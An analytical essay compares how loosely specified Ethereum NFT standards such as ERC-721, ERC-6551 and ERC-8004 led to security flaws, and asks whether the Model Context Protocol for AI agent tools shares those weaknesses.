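# Loosely specified interfaces and inherited functions: security failures in NFT standards, and whether AI agent tool standards will repeat them

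## Interface standards, inherited code and inherited permissions

An interface standard is a published agreement on which functions or messages a program offers and how the program must behave when others use them. It lets developers write software that works with programs they have never seen. Wallets and marketplaces on the Ethereum blockchain depend on a few related interface standards to handle non-fungible tokens (NFTs), the unique ownership records that people buy and sell. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, have a newer standard of the same general kind, called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 to let agents find and use tools such as a file store, a database or a mail account.

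The NFT standards leave much behaviour undefined and coexist in several versions, and developers extend them by stacking one standard on another. It is debatable how far these features caused thefts and flaws. MCP shares these features to some degree, so agent tools might fail in the same ways.

### Contracts, tokens and their standard functions

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, called nodes. The nodes add signed transactions in blocks, and each block is cryptographically linked to the one before it, which makes tampering evident. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Every node that executes it must get the same result, which is then recorded on the blockchain, according to *Non-Fungible Token Security*, a study by Mell and Yaga (2024) for the US standards agency NIST.

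Mell and Yaga define a token as a data record, managed by a smart contract, that represents an asset. Fungible tokens are interchangeable, like dollars in a bank account, while each NFT is unique. An NFT is an entry in the contract's records that pairs an identifying number with the owner's blockchain address. Buyers often mistake it for the asset itself, such as a picture or a house. The contract transfers an NFT by overwriting the owner's address, so anyone who can get the contract to do this can take the token. Under the widely adopted standards, the contract's manager usually cannot reverse the transfer.

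Developers publish the rules for such contracts as Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs), which are numbered design documents. EIPs for application-level contracts are called ERCs. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the functions of a fungible token, and *ERC-721* (Entriken, Shirley and colleagues, 2018) does the same for unique tokens. *ERC-1155 Multi Token Standard* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals) covers contracts that hold many token types, fungible or not. ERC-165, a small helper standard, lets a contract report which interfaces it supports.

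| Function | Where it appears | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `balanceOf` | ERC-20, ERC-721, ERC-1155 | Returns how many tokens an address holds (in ERC-1155, how many of one type) |
| `ownerOf` | ERC-721 | Returns the address that owns a given token |
| `transfer` | ERC-20 | Moves the caller's own tokens to another address |
| `transferFrom` | ERC-20, ERC-721 | Moves tokens from one named address to another, for a caller with the right to do so |
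| `safeTransferFrom` | ERC-721, ERC-1155 | Moves tokens and, if the recipient is a contract, calls it to check that it accepts them |
| `safeBatchTransferFrom` | ERC-1155 | Does the same for several token types in one call |
| `approve` | ERC-20, ERC-721 | Lets another address spend up to a set amount (ERC-20) or move one particular token (ERC-721) |
| `setApprovalForAll` | ERC-721, ERC-1155 | Lets another address, the operator, move all the caller's tokens in that contract |
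| `supportsInterface` | ERC-165, which ERC-721 and ERC-1155 both require | Answers whether the contract supports a given interface |

Two of these need more explanation because many of the later problems involve them. `safeTransferFrom` is called "safe" because it guards against tokens getting stuck. Plain `transferFrom` will send an NFT to a contract that cannot move it again. The safe version calls a function in the recipient's code and cancels the transfer unless that function returns the expected value. This is a callback, a call into someone else's code in the middle of an operation. It protects the token but also temporarily gives control to that code.

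`setApprovalForAll` exists mainly for marketplaces. A seller approves the marketplace's contract once, and the contract can then transfer a token when a buyer pays, even if the seller is offline. This approval covers every token the owner holds in that NFT contract and lasts until the owner revokes it, whereas an approval for a single ERC-721 token ends when that token is transferred.

ERC-165 looks like a safeguard against mixing up contracts, but it guarantees rather little. Reitwießner, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *ERC-165*, treat an interface as a set of function selectors. A selector is a four-byte code that Ethereum derives from a function's name and the types of its inputs. Combining the selectors gives the interface its identifier:

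identifier = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙ

Here each s is one selector and ⊕ is the bitwise "exclusive or". For ERC-721 the result is `0x80ac58cd`. The calculation doesn't include what the functions do or their return types. In Reitwießner and colleagues' sample code, a contract named `Lisa` has two functions with empty bodies and still correctly reports that it supports the interface they belong to. Each contract also reports its own interface support. Hatch (2023) adapted the scheme almost unchanged for another blockchain, Algorand, in *ARC-73*, which warns that a malicious contract may misreport its interfaces.

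### Requirement words, and who enforces them

Standards of this kind grade their requirements with a few capitalised words. The usual definitions come from *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119), which the IETF, an internet standards body, published in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that a developer may depart from the rule for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY marks something optional. Each requirement graded this way is called a clause.

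The choice between SHOULD and MUST can determine whether a security check is optional. In ERC-20, Vogelsteller and Buterin wrote that `transferFrom` SHOULD throw (abort and undo everything) unless the owner has authorised the caller. This check keeps strangers from taking tokens, but on a literal reading a developer with a good enough reason could leave it out. ERC-20 also never refers to RFC 2119, which defines these terms, so readers must judge for themselves how binding the capitalised word is. Three years later, Entriken and colleagues adopted the RFC's definitions in ERC-721 and made the equivalent check a MUST.

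But a MUST binds only those who choose to follow the standard. The blockchain's consensus rules ensure that all nodes execute a contract's code identically, but nodes don't check whether that code complies with an ERC. If the code lets anyone move any token, every node will accept the resulting thefts as valid transactions. *EIP-1* (Becze and Jameson, 2015), the document that governs the proposals, separates "Core" changes, which can require every node to adopt new rules, from ERCs, which are "application-level standards and conventions". *Understanding NFTs from EIP Standards* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ERCs among the "binding" proposals, but this seems to mean binding on developers who want their contracts to count as compliant, since nothing on the blockchain stops anyone from deploying a non-compliant contract.

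Li and Long (2018), in *Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts*, ran an automatic checker over 1,089 deployed token contracts and found violations of token standards in 197, or about 18%. The problem also affects well-known tokens. According to Hgraph's *ERC-20* documentation, the dollar-pegged token USDT returns nothing from functions that should return true or false under the standard. A contract that expects this answer aborts, even when the transfer itself went through correctly. Callers usually handle this with a library that accepts both behaviours.

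### How an agent calls a tool

MCP is an agreement about messages between hosts, clients and servers, and it has no consensus layer. The Model Context Protocol project describes these components in its account of the architecture. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the language model's side of the conversation and creates a client for each outside connection. Each client communicates with exactly one server, which offers the tools. A server can be a small program on the user's machine or a remote service that a company runs.

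The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification dates from July 2026. Its *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as an example. The client requests the server's tool list, and the server returns an entry named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a schema that formally defines the inputs. Here the schema requires one piece of text giving the location. The host passes this entry to the model. When the user wants to know the weather in New York, the model selects the tool and fills in the location, the client sends the call, and the server returns that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The host gives this result to the model, which then continues.

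Ethereum has no real counterpart to the tool description. A contract calls a function by its selector, and a programmer has chosen that function beforehand. An agent chooses a tool at run time, largely by reading prose that the server's developer wrote. The schema constrains the shape of the inputs, while the description tells the model what the tool is for and when to use it. A vague description may lead the model to choose badly, and a malicious one can influence the choice directly.

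The MCP specification lets servers attach annotations, which are structured hints about how a tool behaves, and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted (a MUST). It only recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls (a SHOULD), and it leaves the design of the user's controls to each application. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes human approval as the primary and often the only line of defence against the risks of agents acting on their own. If this is right, an application can omit the main defence and still conform to the specification.

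### How permission reaches the tool

A tool needs permission to read someone's files. For remote servers, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. The client sends a request with no credentials. The server rejects it and lists the permissions required, which OAuth calls scopes (the specification's example is `files:read`). The client then opens an authorization server's page in the browser. Once the user consents there, the client receives an access token, a string of characters unrelated to blockchain tokens. The client attaches this token to every later request.

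If the agent later tries to change a file, the server responds that the token lacks `files:write`, and the client can request a new token. It requests the old scopes along with the new one so that the agent keeps its earlier permissions. This is convenient, but it also means that an agent's authority tends to grow over time. One of the firmer rules is that a server MUST check that a token was issued for that server, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other token. This guards against the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority induces a program that has it to use it for them.

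The authorization scheme is optional. Servers that support authorization over the web SHOULD follow it. Local servers, which exchange messages with the host through the operating system's standard input and output, SHOULD NOT follow it, and instead take their credentials from the environment in which they start. A local server normally runs with the rights of the user who launched it, unless the host or the operating system confines it. There may be no consent screen and no scope. Gaire and colleagues relay a complaint that people use "server" for both local programs and remote services, and so misjudge what a particular server can reach.

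### Two kinds of inheritance

The word "inheritance" turns up on both sides of the comparison with different meanings, and a good deal goes wrong if they merge.

Code inheritance lets a developer reuse an existing program's functions in a new one. In Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, the developer does this by declaring that the new contract "is" the existing one. The sample contract `Lisa` gets its `supportsInterface` function this way. When the developer compiles the new contract, the inherited code becomes part of it, along with any flaws and any assumptions about how the rest of the contract behaves. Correcting the original later does not fix copies already on the blockchain.

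Permission inheritance happens at runtime, when an agent, sub-agent or tool acts with the authority of the user or program that started it. A local MCP server that can read the user's whole home directory has inherited permission even if its developer wrote every line from scratch. The concern is that even bug-free code can use this authority for the wrong party. The fix is to narrow or revoke the authority rather than patch a library.

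An NFT contract built on a shared library corresponds to an MCP server built on one of the SDKs (software libraries) that implement the protocol. A marketplace holding a seller's approval corresponds to a client holding an access token, since the owner explicitly granted both. A local server has no close NFT counterpart, because it has the user's rights without any specific grant, as a result of the user running it.

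### Three claims that evidence could refute

The suspected pattern comes down to three claims, each of which could turn out true of NFTs and false of agent tools.

One claim is that developers implement undefined behaviour differently. ERC-721 (Entriken et al.) does not specify how tokens are created or destroyed, and it allows contracts to reject transfers under their own conditions, such as a blocklist or a pause. MCP similarly leaves open how the user approves a call. A gap alone is little evidence for the claim. If developers all fill it the same way, perhaps because they use the same library, the claim is false for that gap.

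Programs can also mistake one coexisting version of a standard for another, whether the versions are successive editions or sibling standards. ERC-20 and ERC-721 both have a `transferFrom` function that takes two addresses and a number, so the two functions have the same selector. The call itself does not show whether the number is an amount, as in ERC-20, or identifies a token, as in ERC-721. Optional additions are also hard to detect. *ERC-4524* says that a platform has no easy way of telling whether an ERC-20 token supports "permits", a popular extension for approving and transferring in one transaction. MCP starts from a better position because every request in the current version states which version it follows, though the receiving software may still handle that information incorrectly.

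The last is composition failure, in which components that are each sound alone break each other's assumptions when used together. MCP is meant to make servers easy to combine, and it isolates them from one another, but the model works with the tools of all of them at once. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The client SHOULD tell them apart, but the specification does not require it.

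The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Studies of a standard's text can find gaps, but showing that developers filled them differently requires checking actual contracts and libraries, and showing that anyone lost anything as a result requires incident reports. Evidence of confusion between versions comes from counts of which versions are in use and from incidents in which a program handled one version as if it were another. Composition failures are the hardest to find by inspection because each part passes its own review. Evidence for them comes from reconstructed incidents, formal models (mathematical descriptions that a computer can search for a forbidden combination of states) and laboratory tests on agents. A model or a test can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is common. Each community's review practices bear indirectly on all three claims, because flaws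 that reviewers reliably catch do not lead to thefts.

Security failures are also easier to find on Ethereum than in MCP servers. Ethereum contracts and their transactions are public, which is why Li and Long could check a thousand of them. An MCP server may run on one person's laptop and leave no public trace, so a shortage of reported incidents is weaker evidence of security for MCP than it would be for Ethereum.

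## What the NFT standards define and leave undefined

To study the text of the NFT standards, Qi and colleagues downloaded every Ethereum Improvement Proposal in mid-2025, searched for terms such as "nft" and "non-fungible", and checked the matches by hand. They found 213 proposals, 191 of which contained Solidity interface code. They then used a script to extract each function's name, inputs and return values, and any declaration that one interface builds on another.

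Only 30.0% of the 213 NFT proposals are final. Another 30.0% are drafts, and 27.7% are stagnant, meaning nobody has moved them forward for at least six months. The rest are in review (8.0%), in a last call for comments (3.3%) or withdrawn (0.9%). A final proposal has only completed the editorial process, and developers may still ignore it, although Qi and colleagues describe final proposals as "fully adopted and mature". Before 2020 the community rarely produced more than one or two NFT proposals a month. In mid-2022, after the NFT boom, it produced more than ten in some months, and the pace has since slowed.

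Qi and colleagues sorted the functions in these proposals into five groups by purpose:

| Group | Functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | 584 | `balanceOf`, `ownerOf`, `tokenURI` |
| Relationships and listing | 153 | `transferChild`, batch listings |
| Access and permission | 129 | `approve`, `setApprovalForAll` |
| Attribute settings | 114 | Setting a name, symbol or metadata address |
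| Registration and licensing | 84 | Verifying creators, stating licence terms |

Access and permission functions make up about an eighth of the total, but that share doesn't reflect their importance. A single `setApprovalForAll` call can do more damage than any number of calls that look up a token's name.

### A shared core and scattered extensions

Across the 191 proposals, `balanceOf` appears 25 times, `safeTransferFrom` 21 times and `transferFrom` 20 times. These counts are low, but they probably understate how much the proposals share, because a proposal that extends ERC-721 can rely on `balanceOf` without declaring it again. The counts also group functions by name alone, and different functions can have the same name. ERC-721 declares two versions of `safeTransferFrom`, and ERC-1155 declares another with different inputs.

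The links between proposals are better evidence of reuse. Qi and colleagues graphed which proposals extend or reference each standard. Other proposals inherit ERC-165, which contracts use to report the interfaces they support, more widely than any other standard, partly because ERC-721, the other main hub, requires it. But a contract can report an interface whose functions do nothing, so a caller can learn almost nothing from ERC-165 about how a contract behaves.

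This is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion, where Qi and colleagues report "limited interface reuse". Earlier, they call ERC-165 and ERC-721 "heavily reused architectural primitives". I think both descriptions can be true if newer proposals build almost entirely on core standards such as ERC-721 and seldom on one another.

The list of final standards also suggests this, since it includes six for rentals, roles and delegation, and two with the same title, "Public NFT Emote Repository". But Qi and colleagues do not count the links among newer proposals, so this remains an interpretation. They also do not measure the "poor cross-version interoperability" mentioned in their abstract, which would have required running contracts against each other.

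### What ERC-721 leaves to the developer

Counting the functions in ERC-721 misses its largest gap, which is the lack of any function to create ("mint") or destroy ("burn") tokens. Entriken and colleagues left developers to do both "by other means". The standard therefore does not specify who may mint, how many tokens may exist, or whether a contract that receives a newly minted token must first confirm that it can handle one.

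ERC-721 requires a contract to emit a `Transfer` event, a log entry that outside software can read, whenever it creates or destroys a token. Tokens created during the contract's own deployment are exempt, so software that works out ownership from the log alone can miss them. *EIP-6047* (Zhou, 2022) proposes an extension that removes this exemption.

Later developers kept writing the missing functions themselves. Qi and colleagues found the names `mint`, `burn` and `safeMint` more than five times each. They also list poorly protected minting functions among the recurring weaknesses of ERC-721 contracts, because outsiders have used them to create tokens and devalue the existing ones. A contract with this flaw may still conform to ERC-721, which doesn't specify who may mint.

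For the recipient check, however, the standard offers developers both `safeTransferFrom`, which performs the check, and `transferFrom`, which does not. According to a warning in capital letters, anyone who calls `transferFrom` is responsible for confirming that the recipient can handle NFTs, which "may be permanently lost" otherwise.

An early draft of ERC-721 had only the unguarded transfer. In that draft, *ERC-721 Deed Standard*, Entriken, Shirley and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that direct transfers were controversial but blamed any misuse on developers, calling it "an implementation mistake not a standards mistake". They later added a safe version, which suggests that the objection had some merit, but kept the unsafe one. The final text does not explain why. LUKSO's *What is ERC721?*, a page promoting a rival standard, quotes a sentence about giving callers "control over their risk"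 as the official rationale, but that sentence is not in ERC-721.

In ERC-721, metadata, the information about what a token represents, is optional. A contract that includes it gives each token a URI, typically a web address, that leads to a file with a name, a description and an image. Entriken and colleagues considered storing all metadata on the blockchain but rejected this as too expensive. They also allowed the URI to change over time, giving the example of a house, whose picture and occupants change. Someone who buys a digital artwork probably wants its metadata to stay the same, but ERC-721 has no function for declaring that a token's metadata is fixed.

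A token can outlast its image. LUKSO describes NFTs that go blank everywhere at once when a hosting subscription lapses. Qi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 45% of ERC-721 tokens link to "mutable or off-chain resources", but that category includes both files that someone can alter and files that are only stored off the blockchain.

ERC-721 does not guarantee even that tokens can be transferred. Developers may add their own grounds for refusing a transfer, and one example from Entriken and colleagues is a "read only" registry in which every transfer and every approval fails. Such a contract would fully conform to ERC-721, but nobody could ever sell a token from it. A marketplace therefore cannot conclude from conformance that a sale will go through. It also cannot identify a genuine collection by its name, because any contract may use the same name and symbol as another, and the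 standard does not cover how to recognise the well-known one.

Some apparent violations of ERC-721 are allowed by the standard. Its interface marks `transferFrom` as "payable", which means a caller can send money with the call. RareSkills' *A comprehensive guide to the ERC 721 standard and related security issues* reports that many implementations do not follow this part of the specification. But caveats later in the standard explicitly let developers make a payable function refuse money. According to the standard, these caveats were needed because Solidity's interface grammar was "not expressive enough to document the ERC-721 standard". Many of the more important rules, such as who may move a token, appear only in comments beside the code. A compiler ignores comments, so a contract can match every function in the interface and still break these rules.

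ERC-721 also had more than one version from the start. The early draft and the final standard have different ERC-165 identifiers, and an older interface on GitHub includes a `takeOwnership` function that the final standard lacks. The final text lists CryptoKitties, the collectible-cat game for which Shirley first drafted the standard, as compatible only with "an earlier version".

### The case for a small standard

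Entriken, the lead author, deliberately left things out. In *Spotlight #3*, a profile by the crypto data company CoinGecko, Entriken recalls taking up Shirley's draft, studying possible uses, and then making "a minimal standard" with optional features on top. Others were thinking about CryptoKitties, while Entriken had government assets and identities in mind. Entriken told Jensen and Rugaard in *The story of non-fungible tokens* that the aim was to connect different marketplaces with different assets, which might include houses and cars.

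This is a reasonable argument for leaving out minting in particular. A game may want players to breed new cats whenever they like, whereas a land registry needs one office to issue every deed. A minting rule that suited one would have excluded the other, and a marketplace can transfer an existing token without either rule. An interviewee in an article by the news outlet Blockworks similarly says that the standard is "as small as possible" so that any interface can connect to it, and that each provider can design its own minting function, for instance to save on transaction fees.

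A small standard may also be quicker to agree on. According to CoinGecko's profile, ERC-721 rolled out in three months, while ERC-20 took two years. This comparison somewhat overstates ERC-721's speed, because its designers could learn from ERC-20 and because LUKSO dates Shirley's first draft to September 2017, months before Entriken joined.

The argument is weakest where it relies on developers to fill the gaps. In the interview with Jensen and Rugaard, Entriken complains that people copy code from OpenZeppelin, a widely used contract library, without reading it, and that they "copy the wrong code all the time". Entriken gives no figures. If the complaint is right, widespread copying would make contracts more alike, which would weaken the claim that developers fill gaps differently. It would also mean that many developers never notice there was a choice to make.

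There was never full agreement on what ERC-721 should include. David Wong, a cryptographer who took part in the discussions, opposed it because it reuses function names from ERC-20, so no contract can fully comply with both. In *Project Memento*, Wong (2021) writes that his "arguments ended up losing." *ERC-4521* (Campbell, 2021) proposed increasing the overlap by adding ERC-20's `transfer` function to NFTs, so that they would work with contracts built for fungible tokens, but the proposal is stagnant. *ERC-7561* (Xiang, Ben77 and Mingshi S., 2023), a draft, instead removes `safeTransferFrom` and all the approval functions. It argues that newer wallets, which are themselves contracts, need a simpler token.

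### Shirley's retrospective

According to LUKSO, Shirley published a critique of ERC-721 in March 2020, two years after the standard appeared. The critique is also on the website of Flow, a newer blockchain, and it promotes Flow's programming language, Cadence.

Shirley's main criticism of ERC-721 itself is that it assumes only Ethereum addresses can own an NFT, so a CryptoKitty cannot own a pair of sunglasses. Developers who wanted this had to write another standard, ERC-998. Shirley calls it powerful but very difficult to implement properly, and says adding its features to existing ERC-721 tokens is "effectively impossible". That judgement is now only partly right, because a later extension, ERC-6551, gives each NFT its own account that can hold other assets.

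The post's other complaints are about Ethereum itself. An Ethereum contract keeps all its tokens in one list. The CryptoKitties contract had grown to almost two million cats and more than 111 megabytes, and there was no fair way to charge each owner for storage. Cadence instead stores each token in its owner's account. Shirley also argues that, as long as developers follow Cadence's ownership rules and avoid global shared data, this design prevents reentrancy, in which outside code calls back into a contract before the first operation has finished.

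Minting, the recipient check and changeable metadata do not come up. Shirley was troubled by something the standard had fixed too narrowly, at a point when deployed contracts could no longer change. Judging a minimal standard therefore means weighing the problems caused by leaving a question open against those caused by answering it too early.

### Does risk grow with complexity?

Qi and colleagues conclude that security risk in NFT standards "scales with functional complexity". They rate ERC-721 as the easiest of three standards to audit, ERC-1155 as harder, and ERC-6551 as the hardest. Their conclusion is plausible because more functions give auditors more combinations to check, and a flaw in code that many token accounts share could expose thousands of them at once.

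The evidence for it is thin. This part of the study is a review, and of the fifteen sources it cites, ten are blog posts, mostly from companies, and only one is a research paper. Qi and colleagues did not measure complexity on any scale or compare failure rates, and their audit ratings are judgements. ERC-721 is also much older than ERC-6551, so developers have had longer to find its problems and learn how to fix them. Comparing risk would require data on how many contracts use each standard, how long they have run, what they hold and how much their users have lost, none of which is in the text of a proposal. Counting texts can show that a standard leaves a question open or that several standards compete for the same job, but harm depends on what developers then built and who used it.

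Some of the study's examples also don't fit its conclusion well. ERC-1155 is more complex than ERC-721, but it requires the recipient check, which prevents one way of losing tokens that ERC-721 allows. The unprotected minting functions arise where ERC-721 has no rule. ERC-2981, which lets a contract state the royalty due on a sale, is a small extension whose weakness is that nothing on the blockchain enforces payment. In these cases, the risk depends less on how many functions a standard has than on whether it requires the relevant check.

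## Extensions stacked on ERC-721, from rentals to agent identities

ERC-721 doesn't define royalties, rentals or accounts for tokens, so developers who want these features add another standard on top. These extensions rely mainly on ERC-721's `ownerOf` and transfer functions. They also tend to work only if other software supports them, which no standard requires.

### Royalties and rentals

ERC-2981 lets a contract report the royalty due on a sale. A marketplace calls `royaltyInfo` with the token's ID and the sale price, and the contract returns an address and an amount. For a sale at 10 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) with a 5% royalty, it returns the creator's address and 0.5 ETH. The call doesn't transfer the royalty, so the marketplace has to pay it separately. A marketplace that never calls `royaltyInfo` can still complete the sale with an ordinary ERC-721 transfer.

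The token contract can't easily collect royalties, because `transferFrom` doesn't include a sale price. An owner who moves a token between two of their own wallets makes the same call as a marketplace that has just sold it for 10 ETH. A developer could block every transfer that doesn't come through a marketplace that pays royalties, but that would also block gifts. ERC-2981 therefore leaves payment voluntary, and creators lose income when marketplaces don't pay.

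ERC-4907 supports rentals by adding a second role, the user, with an expiry time. The owner names a user with `setUser`, and `userOf` returns that address until the time runs out, so nobody has to send a transaction to end the rental. A game that supports the standard calls `userOf` to decide who may wield a rented sword, but a game written for plain ERC-721 calls `ownerOf` and doesn't let the renter use it. Neither game breaks a rule that applies to it, but the renter has paid for a right that works only in software that checks for it.

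ERC-4907 doesn't specify whether a rental survives a sale of the token either. A contract can remove the user on transfer, which protects the buyer, or keep the user, which protects the renter. Both conform to the standard, so a renter would have to read the contract's code to find out which it does.

### An account for every token

*ERC-6551* (Windle, Giang and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving every NFT its own account, a smart contract that can hold assets and call other contracts. By default, the NFT's holder controls the account, so selling the NFT also hands over whatever the account holds. A shared registry derives the account's address from the NFT's contract and token number, the chain, the code the account will run, and an arbitrary extra value. The proposal was still in review in September 2025.

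ERC-6551 isn't strictly an extension of ERC-721, as Windle and colleagues point out. Token contracts need no changes, and the registry doesn't check that a contract implements ERC-721, so older tokens such as CryptoKitties can have accounts too. But the example account published with the proposal calls the token contract's `ownerOf` whenever it checks who may act, so the account is only as safe as the token contract's records. If a contract's manager can destroy a token and recreate it under a new owner, the manager can also take whatever is in the token's account.

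ERC-721's safe transfer checks a recipient only if its address already has code. People can send assets to an account's address before anyone has deployed the account, and an NFT sent then goes through unchecked. After deployment, the same transfer can fail. The example account has no function for accepting ERC-721 tokens, so a safe transfer to it aborts, while `transferFrom`, which skips the check, succeeds.

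An owner can also lock up an NFT and everything in its account by sending the NFT to that account. Only the account could then send the NFT back, but only the NFT's holder, which is now the account itself, can control the account. Longer loops through several accounts have the same effect. Windle and colleagues consider such loops too hard to prevent on the blockchain and leave the problem to applications.

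Buyers have more to check than an account's balance. One NFT can have several accounts, because different code or a different extra value produces a different address. An account may also accept instructions from people who don't hold the token, so a seller could keep access after the sale without the knowledge of a buyer who hadn't checked the account's code.

### A sale in which every contract behaves as specified

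In Windle and colleagues' own example of fraud, Alice owns token X and puts 10 ETH in its account. Bob offers 11 ETH for the token, assuming that the 10 ETH comes with it, so the bare token is worth about 1 ETH to him. Alice withdraws the money and immediately accepts the offer. Leaving out fees and any other money they have, the holdings change like this:

| Moment | Alice | Token X's account | Bob |
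|---|---|---|---|
| Bob makes the offer | Token X | 10 ETH | 11 ETH |
| Alice withdraws | Token X and 10 ETH | Empty | 11 ETH |
| The sale completes | 21 ETH | Empty | Token X |

Bob has overpaid by 10 ETH, though no contract was faulty. The account executed the token holder's instructions, the token contract carried out an authorised transfer, and the marketplace exchanged the agreed price for the agreed token. There is no reason for a marketplace built for ERC-721 to check for an account, because the offer names only the token.

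Checking the account's balance just before buying the NFT isn't enough. A commenter in the *ERC-6551* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum where developers discuss proposals, imagined an NFT whose account holds a million ETH. In this scenario, the seller colludes with whoever orders the transactions in a block so that the ETH is withdrawn just before the sale goes through.

Windle and colleagues suggest four safeguards:

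- The marketplace records the account's `state`, a value that changes with the account's activity, and voids the offer if the value has changed.
- The marketplace attaches a list of the assets that must still be there when the sale completes.
- A separate contract makes these checks before it approves the order, which works without the marketplace's help.
- The account has a lock that stops the owner from taking assets out while it is on.

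The asset list looks like the best of these because it checks the assets the buyer is paying for. The `state` value is weaker. An account SHOULD update it, so one that never does can still conform. In the example account, it also changes only when the holder acts through the account. If the account had earlier approved another address to spend its ERC-20 tokens, that address could remove them through the token's contract without changing `state`. A lock might also fail to prevent this, depending on how the developer wrote it.

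None of the four is required. Marketplaces SHOULD protect buyers, and accounts MAY also do so. Windle and colleagues place fraud prevention "outside the scope of this proposal".

### Agent identities as NFTs

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) applies ERC-721 to AI agents. It is meant to let agents from different organisations find one another and judge which to trust. It proposes three blockchain registries, for identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. The first draft, from August 2025, gave each agent a number, a web domain and an address, and listed an NFT interface only as a possible future direction.

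A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, made the identity an ERC-721 token. The token's number is the agent's ID, and its metadata link leads to a registration file with the agent's name, description and services, such as the address of an MCP server. The registry also stores a little extra data about each agent. Transfers and approvals come from ERC-721, so existing wallets and marketplaces can handle agents straight away. A marketplace with a blanket approval from `setApprovalForAll` can therefore also move all the agent identities its user holds in that registry.

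ERC-8004's identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, before the proposal was final. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists it as a draft in June, and *AgentValve* (2026), from October, still calls it a proposed standard. The deployed code also differs from the text. In the later draft, feedback scores run from 0 to 100, and the agent must authorise each client in advance. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployed contract accepts scores as large as 10³⁸ and takes feedback from anybody except the agent's owner or operators. A developer who worked from that draft would misread the live registry, although both are called ERC-8004.

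The registry establishes which file belongs to which agent. It can't guarantee that the advertised services work or are harmless, as the later draft acknowledges. A proposal posted in the forum's *ERC-8004* thread in May 2026 adds that the standard has no rule for how trust passes when one agent calls another.

### What the buyer of an agent identity receives

QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), documentation from a company that provides access to blockchains, describes what happens when an identity token changes hands:

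| Part of the agent | After the transfer |
|---|---|
| Control of the identity | The buyer can edit the profile, authorise a wallet or sell the token again |
| Name, description and services | They stay as they were until the buyer changes them |
| Feedback and validation records | They stay attached to the agent's number |
| Agent wallet | The registry clears it, and the buyer must authorise a new one |

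The agent's software and servers are missing from this table because they aren't on the blockchain. A buyer can point the identity at a different service and keep the old one's ratings. QuickNode recommends checking the event log for an abrupt profile change after a transfer, but no rule requires this check.

QuickNode describes the agent wallet as the address the agent signs with, while Xiong and colleagues treat it as the address that receives payments. Clearing it when the agent is sold makes sense either way, since the seller should no longer sign for the agent or collect its income. The later draft of ERC-8004 has no such rule, and its sample registration file also lists a wallet address. The registry can't edit that file, so a client that takes the payment address from it could keep paying the seller until the buyer updates the file.

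Transferable reputation also weakens one reason to behave well. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that weighs the future income from a good reputation against the one-off gain from cheating its clients and starting again. The easier it is to start again, the less reputation restrains the agent. Their model doesn't cover buying an established identity, but doing so would let a cheating agent avoid slowly rebuilding its record. However, an owner who hopes to sell an identity with a good reputation has reason to protect that reputation until the sale.

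For now the records are of little use. Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 identities registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain came without evidence of a payment or a task. The median rated agent needed one more top rating to pass 90 out of 100, which cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. The validation registry wasn't yet running on any of the three, so buyers had no validation history to check.

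Xiong and colleagues also suspect that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, belong to coordinated groups. Their evidence is that these reviewers received their first funds from the same source as other reviewers. This suggests coordination, but strangers who use the same exchange could also share a source. They did not establish whether false ratings cost anyone money. On Base, the median agent whose payments they could trace had received 70 cents.

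*The Rise of the Agent Economy, Part 2*, a code review by the security company CertiK, found a problem in how the identity registry uses ERC-721. The registry runs the recipient check before registration is complete, and the recipient's code can pass the token on during that call. The registry then finishes writing the agent's details after ownership has changed, and software that follows the log may record a "stale identity". CertiK doesn't regard this as identity theft. The review also found that an arithmetic overflow in the feedback registry could make an agent's average rating negative even if nobody had given a negative rating.

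### Putting one extension inside another

Some developers keep an ERC-8004 identity inside the ERC-6551 account of another NFT, such as a cartoon character. Selling the character then sells the agent too. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* instead permanently links the agent identity to a "master" NFT, whose holder controls the identity. In both designs, transferring the other NFT changes who controls the agent without moving the identity token.

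This undermines the wallet safeguard. The registry clears the agent wallet when the identity token moves, but in these sales the token doesn't move. The seller's wallet stays authorised until the buyer replaces it, unless another contract intervenes, which ERC-8217 doesn't require. The ban on rating one's own agent is weakened too, because the registered owner may now be a contract instead of the person who controls the agent. That matters less, since an owner can already get around the ban with a new wallet, as Xiong and colleagues note. Both problems follow from the published designs, but they only become visible when the standards are read together.

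Developers in the *Add ERC 8217* forum thread ran into a related problem. The obvious check for a link, whether the same address owns both tokens, wrongly rejects a valid link when the agent's own account holds the character, because `ownerOf` returns the account's address and not the person's. One participant proposed a shared rule listing the acceptable holders, and another warned that if developers each guessed at the rule, they would get different answers from the same records. The developer leading the proposal eventually replied that ERC-8217 covers a single contract per chain and that custom setups like this fall outside it.

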